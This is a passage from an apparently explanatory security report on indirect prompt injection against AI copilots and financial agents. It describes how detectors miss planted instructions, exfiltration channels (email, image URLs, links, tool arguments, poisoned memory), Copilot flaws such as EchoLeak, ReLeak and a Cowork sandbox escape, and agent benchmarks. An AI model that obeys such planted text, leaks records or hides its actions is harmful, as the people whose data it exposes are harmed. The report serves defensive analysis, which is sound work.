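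Detectors split in much the same way on legal contracts. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, ran eleven detectors on 683 private and 510 public contracts. Two detectors flagged every public contract even before it contained a planted instruction. Another flagged no contracts, and its scores separated attacked contracts from clean ones about as well as random guessing would.

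The two studies report different results for individual products. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 41% to 95% of the harmless documents in LongPIBench, depending on the job, but about 1% or less of the contracts. A buyer therefore can't assume that a false-alarm rate for one kind of document applies to another, and would need to measure it on the company's own invoices.

Heimann and colleagues also tested dilution directly by scoring each planted instruction alone and then inside a contract. The first version of ProtectAI's detector recognised three of four plainly worded instructions on their own, but flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained those three. The researchers had already split the contracts into 512-token pieces, so a few hundred words of harmless text were enough to hide the instruction from this detector.

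Of the seven detectors that raised no alarm on most clean contracts, none recognised more than two of five planted instructions written in contract language, even when each instruction was tested in isolation. Shortening the input to reduce dilution therefore can't help these detectors catch the instructions they missed.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports that three widely available detectors rarely gave borderline scores when they were wrong. They gave the attacks they missed an average probability of 1% or less of being attacks. A company that sent only borderline cases to a person for review would therefore catch few of these attacks.

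### Splitting a document into pieces

A short instruction is easier to find in a short text, so one defence is to cut the document into segments, scan each one, and reject the document if any segment looks hostile. Liu and colleagues tried this with segments of different sizes. Smaller segments generally led to fewer missed attacks but many more false alarms, and no size balanced the two well for any detector.

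The false alarms follow from simple arithmetic, which *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) sets out. If a detector wrongly flags a harmless segment with probability p, and a document has N segments, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^N

That study's method splits a 2,000-word document into 402 segments. With a 1% error rate per segment, the chance of at least one error is 98%. This assumes that errors in different segments are independent. In practice, similar passages tend to trigger the same error, so the real chance is probably lower, but it still rises with the number of segments.

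Under the same formula, a detector could wrongly flag only 0.0025% of harmless segments, or one in 40,000, to keep false alarms at 1% of documents with 402 segments. A stricter threshold can achieve this if the detector scores attacks clearly higher than harmless text. For example, at 2,000 words, the detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* would score a random attack above a random harmless document 99.8% of the time. If the scores overlap more, a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks.

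Scanning a document in segments can also miss an instruction that an attacker has split across several passages. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 61.4% of the time on average across seven models, against 32.8% for the baseline. A filter that scans passages one at a time could correctly pass every one and still let the attack through. Changing the filter's threshold doesn't solve this, because the evidence lies in the combination of passages. The filter would have to read them together, which brings back the problem of dilution.

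A large language model can do that kind of reading, but it costs more to run. In the contract study, Claude Opus 4.8 was told to check what each suspicious passage addressed and what it would do. It raised no false alarms on the clean contracts, and it perfectly separated the attacked contracts from their clean originals when the planted text tried to direct the review. However, those planted instructions were complete sentences in a single document.

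*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) covers a harder case, in which a model has to find attacks spread over an agent's activity logs. The model missed attacks among the routine entries even though the logs, at most 133,000 tokens long, fit well within its million-token context window. It caught more when it received a small selection of entries instead of the full log.

### Where the instruction sits

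In LongPIBench, a planted instruction generally worked better in the middle or at the end of a document than at the front. On code reviews, the success rate rose from 53% at the front to 87% at the end. On emails it rose from 62% to 70%, which is within the margin of error, and on CVs it was 100% at every position.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, tested how the position of planted text affects agents that use tools, counting only cases in which the agent had read the text. GPT-4o followed the planted text 40% of the time when it was at the start or in the middle of a document or message, and 51% when it was at the end. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2% to 6% in office workflows, but position made almost no difference in coding tasks. Guo and colleagues suggest that text near the end has more influence because it is closer to the agent's next action.

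The type of source mattered more than where in it the text was planted. In banking tasks, GPT-4o followed planted text 55% of the time in web pages and reviews, 46% in files and transaction records, 36% in emails, and 13% in cloud documents. The order differed between models, so a company can't assume that its copilot will follow planted text in emails as rarely as GPT-4o did.

In the coding tasks, attacks had only a weak tendency to succeed less often in longer files, and it was not statistically significant. In the paired passages, length alone also barely changed how often attacks on undefended models succeeded.

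Most failed attacks left no obvious trace. When GPT-5.4 didn't follow the planted text, it explicitly rejected the text in a third of cases and otherwise carried on as if the text weren't there. GPT-4o rejected the text in fewer than 1% of failed attacks. A security team that watches for refusals would therefore miss most failed attacks and the warning they could give.

### When length works against the attacker

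A long task can also protect an agent, because the agent may finish before it reaches the planted text. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, gave GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks and planted an instruction in the result of its first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call. Success fell from 60% at the first result to 0% at the fourth, with 20 trials at each depth:

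| Tool result with the instruction | Agents that reached it | Of those, agents that obeyed | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 | 12 (67%) | 60% |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 (57%) | 20% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 (29%) | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% |

The overall rate is the chance that the agent reads the instruction multiplied by the chance that it then obeys. Most of the fall occurs because the agent becomes less likely to read the instruction. In one task, the user asked what meetings were coming up, and the agent checked the calendar, answered and stopped, so it never opened the contact list that held the planted text. Every task came with a sequence of only three tools, so an agent could reach the fourth and fifth results only by making calls that the task didn't need. The zeros at those depths are therefore very weak evidence about longer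 tasks.

The share of agents that obeyed after reading the instruction also fell, from 67% at the first result to 29% at the third. Rashidi suggests that earlier harmless results may anchor the agent to its task. Only seven agents reached the third result, so the difference could easily be chance. Guo and colleagues found that reading order had little effect in 1,440 tests, but attacks in those tests rarely succeeded, which left little room for order to matter.

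Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't obey the planted instruction at any depth. However, in 9 of the 20 trials with the instruction planted in the first result, it called no tools and so never read the instruction. The other 11 trials are better evidence of resistance, because it used tools and still didn't obey.

These results are compatible with LongPIBench because the two test different kinds of length. In LongPIBench, the model receives the entire document, so the planted text always reaches it, and extra length can only affect the detector and the model's response. In Rashidi's tasks, each additional step is another chance for the agent to stop before it reads the planted text.

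An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a detector misses 20% of planted instructions in short documents and 80% in long ones, and the model obeys half of those that reach it. If the model always receives the document, the attack succeeds 10% of the time with a short document and 40% with a long one. If an agent opens the long document in only 20% of its runs, the attack succeeds 8% of the time, less often than with the short document, even though the detector misses more instructions in long documents.

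The accounts-payable copilot is closer to the first situation. The clerk asked it to check every invoice, so it can't finish early without failing the task. Similarly, the agent in Rashidi's file tasks usually had to search for a file and then open it, and an instruction in the second result succeeded in three of four tasks.

Rashidi recommends screening at least the first tool result, because 12 of the 18 successful attacks came from it, and also the second for tasks that involve files. This copilot's first result is a list of emails from the mailbox search, and the suppliers' PDFs arrive over many later calls, so screening only the first two results would leave most of the invoices unchecked.

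## How tool access turns a misled model into a data leak

When a model obeys a planted instruction, it produces only text. For supplier bank details to leak, other software has to retrieve them and send them outside the pump company. That software does both because the requests come from a copilot logged in as an employee.

### From a hostile invoice to a leaked ledger

Suppose an attacker sends one of the week's invoices as a PDF that includes an instruction to send the supplier list to an outside address. The copilot opens the PDF because the clerk told it to check every invoice, so no employee has to read the document or even know that it arrived.

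The model must then treat the sentence as part of its job, and ordinary wording helps the attacker here. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim Security got a hostile email past Microsoft's injection filter by writing it as a request to the person receiving it and never mentioning AI. An accounts-payable mailbox is full of genuine requests to people, so a filter has little basis for telling a hostile one apart.

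Next, the model writes a tool call to the ledger. The ledger software checks that the clerk's account may read supplier records, and returns the rows. The model then writes a call to the email tool, with the rows in the message. The mail software checks that the account may send email, and sends the message.

Both checks worked as designed. The ledger's log contains a query from the clerk's account, and the mail log contains a message from the team's address, as on any other working day. Only the size of the query and the unfamiliar recipient could reveal the theft.

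### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program in the copilot's position a confused deputy, because an attacker tricks it into using authority that the attacker lacks. Ravia compares the model to a type of Unix program that runs with elevated rights even when an ordinary user starts it. That user can misuse the program to reach files they couldn't otherwise access.

One remedy is to check each request against the access rights of whoever is really behind it. This is hard with a copilot because the clerk's request and the attacker's sentence are in the same input, and the tool call doesn't record which one prompted it. The ledger software receives only the name of the clerk's account.

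How much data an attacker can reach depends on the permissions of the account the agent uses. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across Outlook, Teams and SharePoint, runs with the permissions of whoever is using it, according to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*. This stops employees from using the agent to open files they couldn't open themselves, but an outsider who misleads the agent can reach everything the employee can open.

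The clerk also has access to much more data than the task requires. If 90 suppliers sent invoices this week, the job needs 90 sets of bank details, but the copilot can query all 4,000. The loss could be larger if the clerk forwards the malicious invoice to the finance director, whose copilot summarises it. The same sentence could then expose payroll files and bank statements, with no further work by the attacker.

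### Five kinds of outbound channel

Direct sending is the simplest channel. The model writes an email or chat message, and software delivers it to the attacker.

A copilot that can't send data itself can still leak it through a link. The attacker gets the model to put stolen data into the link's address, and when the user clicks, the browser sends that address to the attacker's server. The attack works only if the user clicks, and the user may notice something odd first.

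With an image, the user doesn't have to click anything. Browsers load images automatically, so the browser sends the data, which is in the image's address, as soon as the answer appears. If no picture comes back, the user sees what looks like a broken image.

The fourth channel is the arguments of a tool call, which are the values the model fills in. If an outside company runs the tool, it receives those values. Suppose the pump company adds a currency converter from a developer it doesn't know. The converter needs only an amount and two currencies, but a dishonest developer could use the tool description to request the supplier's record as well. The model receives that description at the start of every session, so this attacker doesn't need to send an invoice. Data can also leak through an honest tool, such as a web search, if text planted in an invoice affects what the model types into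 it. Someone who had tampered with the model's training could also set it to make such calls on a chosen trigger, without any hostile text from a supplier or tool developer.

Stored memory can delay the leak, because some copilots save notes about a user and load them into later sessions. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of flaws in Microsoft's copilots, demonstrates this with a doctored biography of Albert Einstein. The user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise it and answered a harmless-looking question at the end of the summary. Copilot then saved a planted instruction as a memory. From then on, whenever the user pasted a password into a new chat, Copilot sent it to an outside server.

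Microsoft had fixed this flaw by December 2025. But Embrace The Red points out that as late as April 2026, Microsoft's documentation still said that memory changes leave no entries in the audit log. An administrator would therefore have struggled to find out who had been affected. A similar flaw called CoSnitch affected the consumer version of Copilot. According to the United Nations University, memories planted there survived password changes, sign-outs and a switch to another device, which are the usual first steps after someone breaks into an account.

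Memory also weakens the precaution of opening outside documents in one session and the ledger in another. A finance team might do this to keep untrusted content away from private data, but an instruction saved to memory from an outside document carries over into the ledger session.

### How much each channel can carry

At about four characters to a token, a 60-token ledger row is 240 characters long. If a web address can hold 2,000 characters, one image request can carry eight suppliers' details, and leaking the whole ledger of 4,000 suppliers would take 500 requests. An email can hold far more, but the model still has to write out every row. In the Copilot Studio demonstration described below, the researchers estimated that an agent could leak about 100 rows at a time, so the whole ledger would take about 40 messages.

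These limits disappear if the attacker can steal a link to the records instead of the records themselves, because a link fits in an image address that is far too short to hold a ledger. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes download links that Cowork could create for any file its user had access to. Anyone who opened such a link got the file without logging in.

### The Microsoft Copilot cases

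Researchers have been finding such channels in Microsoft's assistants since 2023, when a researcher reported that Bing Chat could leak data through images (*Copirate 365 at DEF CON*). Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address the problem, followed by the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many other paths remained, as the later cases show.

**Copilot Studio (fixed April 2025).** Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on an agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents. The target was a replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built and Microsoft had used as a showcase. The agent acted on any email that reached its inbox and could query customer records in Salesforce, a sales database. The researchers first got it to reveal the names of its files and tools, then emailed instructions that used those names.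 It sent back a whole file of account owners and dozens of full customer records. Nobody clicked anything. No employee was using the agent at the time, so the records at risk were those its own database connection could reach, which covered every customer.

Microsoft didn't say how it fixed the flaw. Judging by Zenity Labs' tests, it mainly added a filter that recognised the malicious emails. The agent could still query the records and send email, so a malicious email worded differently could get past the filter and cause the leak again.

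**EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711, June 2025).** Microsoft 365 Copilot couldn't send email by itself, as Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out, so Aim Security's researchers used an image. Three protections stood in the way:

- The injection filter on incoming text missed the hostile email.
- A second filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but only when they were in the most common format.
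- The browser loaded images only from a list of approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request.

Teams thus became a second confused deputy. The browser allowed requests to Teams, and Teams forwarded the data to a server that the browser would have blocked.

The victim only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. They didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing one long email that covered many workplace topics. Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including retrieved files and the entire chat history. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. Ravia knew of no setting that a customer's administrator could have used to prevent the attack.

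**CVE-2026-24299**, fixed in March 2026, involved a Copilot feature, present by October 2025, that displayed previews of small web pages in the chat. Copilot removed images from those pages, but web pages can also load fonts from outside servers, and the approved list for fonts was looser than the one for images. The preview normally stayed closed until the user clicked on it, but planted text could get Copilot to open it without the user asking.

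In one demonstration, the victim opened a shared Word document and typed "hi there" to Copilot, which then searched the victim's mailbox and sent an email's contents to the researcher's server. According to Embrace The Red, an attacker could have taken any data the user could access. The approved list also varied between the applications that host Copilot, so a test in Word would not have shown whether Excel was safe.

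**Copilot Cowork (May 2026).** Cowork could message its own user without asking for approval. Those messages could contain external images, which leaked data when the user opened the message. The attack therefore needed a click, but few people would hesitate to open a message from their own assistant. In PromptArmor's example, the victim had files with personal and financial data in SharePoint or OneDrive. The victim uploaded a "skill", a file of add-on instructions for the agent, that contained the planted text. Of these cases, this is the closest to the dishonest currency converter, because the user installed the hostile text as an add-on. Willison (2026) summarises the case in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* and does not mention a fix or any real theft.

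PromptArmor also found a way out of Cowork's sandbox, the sealed environment that is supposed to keep the agent's code off the network. That flaw exposed any data the agent could reach.

The SearchLeak attack (CVE-2026-42824, June 2026) needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The text in the link went into Copilot's search box as though the user had typed it. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the attack exposed emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. Training a model to distrust documents wouldn't help much here, because the hostile text arrived as the user's own request.

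Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, but its severity score was only 6.5 out of 10 because the victim has to click a link, according to The Next Web. The outlet also reports that Varonis had already used a one-click attack, Reprompt, against the personal version of Copilot. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) says that Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers and that there were no reports of active exploitation.

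*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, August 2026) showed that a malicious document could give an attacker a live connection to a victim's Copilot chat.

**ReLeak (December 2026).** Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more attacks. The work came from researchers at Cato AI Labs, the team that had found EchoLeak before Cato Networks bought Aim Security, and not from criminals. As in EchoLeak, an unread email was enough, and the victim only had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the three channels:

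- Copilot put confidential data in an image's address, and Microsoft's Bing service fetched the image.
- Copilot saved an Office or PDF file containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background processing later accessed the file, which sent the data out.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data directly to an outside server, from a sandbox that was supposed to have no network access.

*Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the attacks put at risk all the work emails, chats and files that Copilot could read. Microsoft has patched all three flaws.

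### What the sequence shows about repairs

Data leaked through images from Bing Chat in 2023, from Copilot in 2025, and from both Cowork and Copilot in 2026. Microsoft closed particular paths to an outside server, but researchers kept finding another Microsoft service that would make the request. New features also added new channels, as Faisal observes about file creation and code execution. A company will therefore learn little about the next attack by checking whether the last published one still works on its copilot.

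The sequence doesn't show that Copilot is getting less safe, because it covers several products and more people may be looking for flaws now than in 2023. Researchers also publish the attacks that work and rarely the ones that fail. Most of these teams belong to companies that sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. But Microsoft confirmed and patched most of the flaws, so they were almost certainly real.

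The time that repairs take is easier to measure. The table covers the cases with a known report date:

| Flaw | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed | Time open after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | about 4 months |
| Copilot Studio agent | 21 February 2025 | 24 April 2025 | 62 days |
| Reprompt | August 2025 | January 2026 | about 5 months |
| CVE-2026-24299 | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 140 days |
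| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | about 8 months |
| ReLeak, code sandbox | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28 to 50 days |
| ReLeak, saved files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83 to 105 days |
| ReLeak, images | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87 to 109 days |

Microsoft fixed the code sandbox flaw fastest, and it was the only one of the three ReLeak flaws that the company rated critical. Even so, customers were unknowingly exposed for at least four weeks after Microsoft learned of it. For most of the other flaws, the exposure lasted two months or more. Microsoft applied the fixes on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything, but a finance team also had no way to speed them up.

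### Has anyone used these attacks?

There is no public evidence that criminals exploited any of the Copilot flaws described here. For EchoLeak, Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. For ReLeak, Cato says it knows of no affected customers. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence because Microsoft runs the servers that the stolen data would have passed through. An outside researcher would hear of a theft only if a victim noticed and spoke up.

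Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. That is fair in the sense that the attack worked on a product in daily use, but only researchers are known to have carried it out.

Victims might well not notice a leak. In EchoLeak, the planted text also included an instruction to leave the email out of Copilot's answer, so the user would have seen at most a broken image. The request to the attacker's server could come from Microsoft's network instead of the victim's computer, so the company's own monitoring would miss it. The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence that there were none, especially for the memory flaws, which left no audit trail, but it would be just as wrong to assume hidden thefts. The cases do establish that the attacks worked on real products for months at a time.

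### What a long context adds to the harm

In the Word demonstration, the planted text had to make Copilot search the mailbox for an email and then send out the email's contents. EchoLeak could skip the search and take the most sensitive information already in the context. A million-token window may hold a lot of it. By the time the accounts-payable copilot opens the hostile invoice, its context may already contain bank details, earlier emails and the clerk's questions about an overdue account, all from that morning's work.

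Preloaded records help the attacker in three ways. First, the model has to obey fewer planted requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it obeys each one 70% of the time, independently of the others. An attack that needs a query and a message succeeds 49% of the time, but with the records already loaded it needs only the message and succeeds 70% of the time. Second, the attacker doesn't have to know what the ledger is called, whereas Zenity Labs first had to discover the names of the agent's files and tools. Third, the theft adds no query to the ledger's log, which removes one of the two clues an investigator might have had.

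When the copilot can query the ledger at any time, a long context usually doesn't raise the maximum loss, because the clerk's permissions already set it. A long context does make a leak more likely and harder to spot. It can also raise the maximum in two cases. If the company withdraws the copilot's access to the ledger partway through a session, the rows already loaded stay in the context and can still leak. The clerk may also have pasted in something that no permission covers, such as a password or a personal bank statement. The copilot can leak that statement for as long as it remains in the conversation, even without access to the bank.

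## What tests of financial agents have found

The Copilot flaws show that a misled assistant can leak records, but not how often it would. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often attacks on financial agents succeed. Each puts an agent in a simulated institution with tools and a database, where an attacker tries to persuade it to break the rules.

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 31 scenarios built from real regulatory cases, such as loan approvals and reviews of cross-border transfers. The agent can change each scenario's database, so the test checks what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Yang and colleagues used eight techniques to attack each of the 107 vulnerabilities in the scenarios, for a total of 856 attacks, and added 107 legitimate requests to measure false alarms.

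*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four customer-service agents at an invented bank with 17 tools and 698 internal policy documents. A second model played a fraudulent caller who changed tactics during the conversation. Of the 107 tasks, 90 were divided equally among ten kinds of fraud, and the other 17 were longer, multi-step attacks. The agents stayed secure in 49% to 65% of the tasks.

FinVault's results vary more, as this selection from its ten models shows:

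| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Vulnerabilities opened by at least one technique |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

In both benchmarks, the attacker usually talks to the agent directly. Even FinVault's "prompt injection" attacks are fake system notices and tool outputs that the attacker types in. These rates therefore measure how agents respond to a dishonest customer or employee, and are poor evidence of how they would respond to an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice. Developers have since replaced the models FinVault tested, and the four in FraudBench are open models or Google's cheaper ones, so neither set of rates applies to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

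### Eight tries at every weakness

A vulnerability counts as opened if any of the eight techniques works, so the right-hand column can't be lower than the average success rate and is usually much higher. On Haiku 4.5, 57 of the 856 attacks succeeded and opened 28 of the 107 vulnerabilities, about one for every two successful attacks.

If each attack had an independent 6.7% chance, eight tries would open a vulnerability with probability

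1 − (1 − 0.067)^8 = 43%

The measured figure is 26% because the successes were concentrated in a few vulnerabilities. Several techniques worked against each of these, while none of the eight worked against most of the others. This helps defenders a little, since fixing one weak workflow can stop several attacks.

Sonnet 4.5 let through 63 attacks, slightly more than Haiku, but they opened only 22 vulnerabilities, six fewer than Haiku. Haiku therefore did better against an attacker with one try, and Sonnet did better against an attacker who tries everything. The difference of six vulnerabilities is too small to be a basis for choosing between the models.

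Averaged over the ten models, role-playing worked 33% of the time and encoded text 21%. Yang and colleagues conclude that persuasion beats technical tricks. The Claude models don't follow the pattern closely. Sonnet 4.5 gave way most often, 14% of the time, to requests that escalated gradually over several turns. (For gradual escalation on Qwen3-Max, the paper's discussion gives 64.5% and its table 38.3%. Only the table's figure is consistent with that model's 50% average.)

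The breakdown by line of business is unreliable. Yang and colleagues report that insurance was the easiest area to attack on most models and that credit was one of the harder ones. They suggest that insurance work leaves more room for discretion. But their list of scenarios puts insurance claims under credit, and supply-chain finance and debt collection under insurance. The published percentages match the number of attacks in that list, so they probably don't compare insurance with credit.

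### How many of the failures were leaks?

Information leakage accounts for 13 of FinVault's 107 vulnerabilities, or 12%. The paper gives no separate attack success rate for these 13, and it can't be calculated from the totals. The 28 vulnerabilities successfully exploited on Haiku 4.5 could include all 13 or none. Even on Qwen3-Max, 15 vulnerabilities were not exploited, and these could include all 13 leakage cases.

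Yang and colleagues also count some responses that don't reveal anyone's records as disclosure of inside information. In one example, an attacker who claims to be writing an academic paper gets advice from the agent on buying shares ahead of an announcement.

FraudBench reports leaks separately. In its data-exfiltration tasks, a caller tries to get information they aren't entitled to. In its prompt-injection tasks, the agent reads records or messages containing text that looks like an instruction. These tasks are closer to the case of the hostile invoice.

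| Agent | Secure, all 107 tasks | Secure, data exfiltration | Secure, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.5% | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 57.9% | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.3% | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.5% | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Together, the agents stayed secure in 28 of 36 exfiltration attempts (78%), compared with 56% across all tasks. Money-mule schemes, in which a caller uses an account to move someone else's money, lowered the overall rate because the agents handled only 5 of 36 safely.

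Nine tasks with one trial each are too few to measure an agent's success rate precisely. A score of eight out of nine is compatible with a true rate from 52% to nearly 100%, and five out of nine with 21% to 86%. If two equally good agents defended 13 of their 18 tasks between them, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three tasks about 29% of the time, so these scores don't show that Gemini 3.6 Flash protects data better than gpt-oss-120b. Pai and Xian call the results preliminary and plan four trials per task.

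The grading is another reason for doubt, because a small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, read each transcript and decided whether the agent had stayed secure. Pai and Xian designed an automatic check of tool calls and leaked fields but didn't use it in these runs. They warn that the judge can pass a conversation in which the agent disclosed something before refusing, which is a critical error in a test of exfiltration. The same model also played the caller, and a more capable attacker might have done better. The test included no honest customers, so the results don't show whether agents that stayed secure would also turn away legitimate callers. Pai and Xian both work at LeanMCP, whose AI gateway carried the test traffic.

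### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also send financial records to the wrong place when nobody is attacking it. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) built a deliberately flawed portfolio-management system with two analyst agents and an investment-adviser agent. Among its flaws, the agents passed each other clients' full financial profiles, and a compliance step had them check a client's bank account number with a calculator tool.

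The system ran once on each of five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each run leaked five to eight items, none of which appeared in the final answer, so someone who checked only that answer would have missed the leaks.

Since the researchers built in the flaws, the demonstration doesn't show how often real systems leak. Most of the items also stayed inside the system, in messages between agents or in shared memory. That is careless handling, but it is exfiltration only if an outsider can read them. Data in tool requests is more worrying, because a tool call can send it outside the system. The paper's text says that every model sent sensitive data to tools, but its results table lists none for GPT-4o and one to three items for the others.

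AgentLeak's larger test included 250 finance scenarios, each run on the same five models. In about 20% of runs, the final answer contained data the task didn't need. In another 45%, such data appeared in the agents' messages or shared memory but not in the final answer. El Yagoubi and colleagues count any unnecessary sharing as a leak, even between agents in the same system, so these percentages don't measure how often data was stolen.

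### When an earlier message makes a request unsafe

A request to move money between a caller's own accounts is normally routine, but a bank's agent should refuse it if the caller admitted ten minutes earlier that the money is another company's payroll. Similarly, a correct recovery code normally helps prove who someone is, but a correct code straight after a near miss suggests guessing.

Pai and Xian built FraudBench around the problem that a rule checking only the current request will approve a transfer if the owner and accounts are in order. The judge therefore grades the whole conversation. In the 17 longer attacks, a caller typically reveals something damaging and then makes an ordinary request. The two stronger agents stayed secure in nine and eight of these attacks, and the two weaker ones in four each.

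The same thing could happen to the pump company. Someone claiming to be a supplier could email the accounts-payable mailbox and get the amount of the last payment wrong, then email again with the right amount and ask which bank account is on file. A copilot that considered only the second email would probably answer.

A long session may make such mistakes more likely. The warning sign ends up further back in the input, and compaction could remove it. If the summary records that the supplier confirmed the payment but leaves out the failed attempt, the copilot can't identify the request as suspect. FraudBench doesn't test this. Pai and Xian plan to rerun some of the tasks with only the latest turn, which would help show whether agents use the earlier evidence.

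Pai and Xian also tested what happens when an agent has to find the bank's rules for itself. In the main runs, the agent's search tool returned the relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to search all 698 documents, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. Pai and Xian attribute the drop to imperfect searching, which is plausible, but chance may account for part of it because only 21 of the 107 tasks had policy documents assigned to them and each setting was run only once.

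### Guard models

Yang and colleagues also ran three guard models, a kind of safety filter, on FinVault's attacks and legitimate requests:

| Guard model | Attacks flagged | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged legitimate requests more often than attacks, so its warnings were, if anything, evidence that a request was legitimate. Yang and colleagues consider Llama Guard 4 the most practical of the three, but it would still interrupt about 300 of every 1,000 legitimate requests.

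Both Llama Guard models sort text into general categories of harm, such as non-violent crime and privacy. A request to approve a loan rarely looks like either, and whether it is improper depends on the bank's own limits. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught the fewest attacks, even though its policy was written for financial risks.

Half of the attacks succeeded against an agent running Qwen3-Max without a guard. Yang and colleagues cite this rate as evidence that existing defences fail, but they don't report how many attacks would succeed against an agent with a guard.

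### Hostile text in a bank transfer

Anyone who knows a customer's account number can put text into that customer's records by sending a small payment with a message. In April 2026, Vissers and Van hamme of the security company Blue41 described a test of this on a European bank's AI assistant. They sent €0.02 to a customer's account, with an instruction in the transaction description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, the bank's software retrieved the description along with the other records, and the model followed the instruction.

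The assistant displayed a phishing message that looked like the bank's own request to log in again, but no records left the bank. Customers have good reason to trust a message inside their bank's app, particularly one that can mention their real transactions, though an attacker would still have needed the customer to act on it.

The bank already had filters, but the description didn't look hostile on its own. Blue41 discussed several remedies with the bank, including giving the model fewer transaction fields and restricting the links it can produce. It then retested the assistant and confirmed that the bank's fix worked. Blue41 also recommends monitoring how assistants behave, which is the service it sells. Its account shows that the attack was possible but gives no success rate. The current version of the account doesn't name the bank.

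Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes an assistant at the testers' own business bank. The bank's website ran parts of the assistant's answers as web code in the customer's browser, so an attacker could hide text in an invoice PDF to take over the customer's logged-in session. The testers used the session only to retrieve the user's email address, but an attacker could have requested other data in the same way.

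The testers also got the attack to work through payment references, but they repeated some of the instructions in their own question to the assistant, so that version wasn't fully automatic. They reported the flaw on 13 July 2026, and the bank fixed it two days later. As with the Copilot flaws, the problem involved both the language model and an ordinary web-security mistake, which the bank could repair without making the model harder to mislead.

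### Customers' own agents

Banks also have to deal with agents they didn't build. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that unvetted agents were accessing US bank accounts, and that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley were among the banks trying to contain the risk. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes these agents as customers' personal assistants. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that some attempted transactions that breached bank policy.

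The banks responded mainly by restricting what outside agents may do. Barmann (2026), in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, reports that they were rewriting their terms of service to ban bots such as Meta's Muse. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, gives more detail:

- Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customer accounts or carry out transactions on its platforms. Customers can still give certain data-sharing services limited, read-only access.
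- Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it has worked out who is liable for payments they authorise. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account.
- JPMorgan said it would block agents from client accounts.

The banks had a financial motive as well as a security one. They told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which would cost the banks money. Smaller banks, by contrast, are letting agents access accounts, the journalist Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*.

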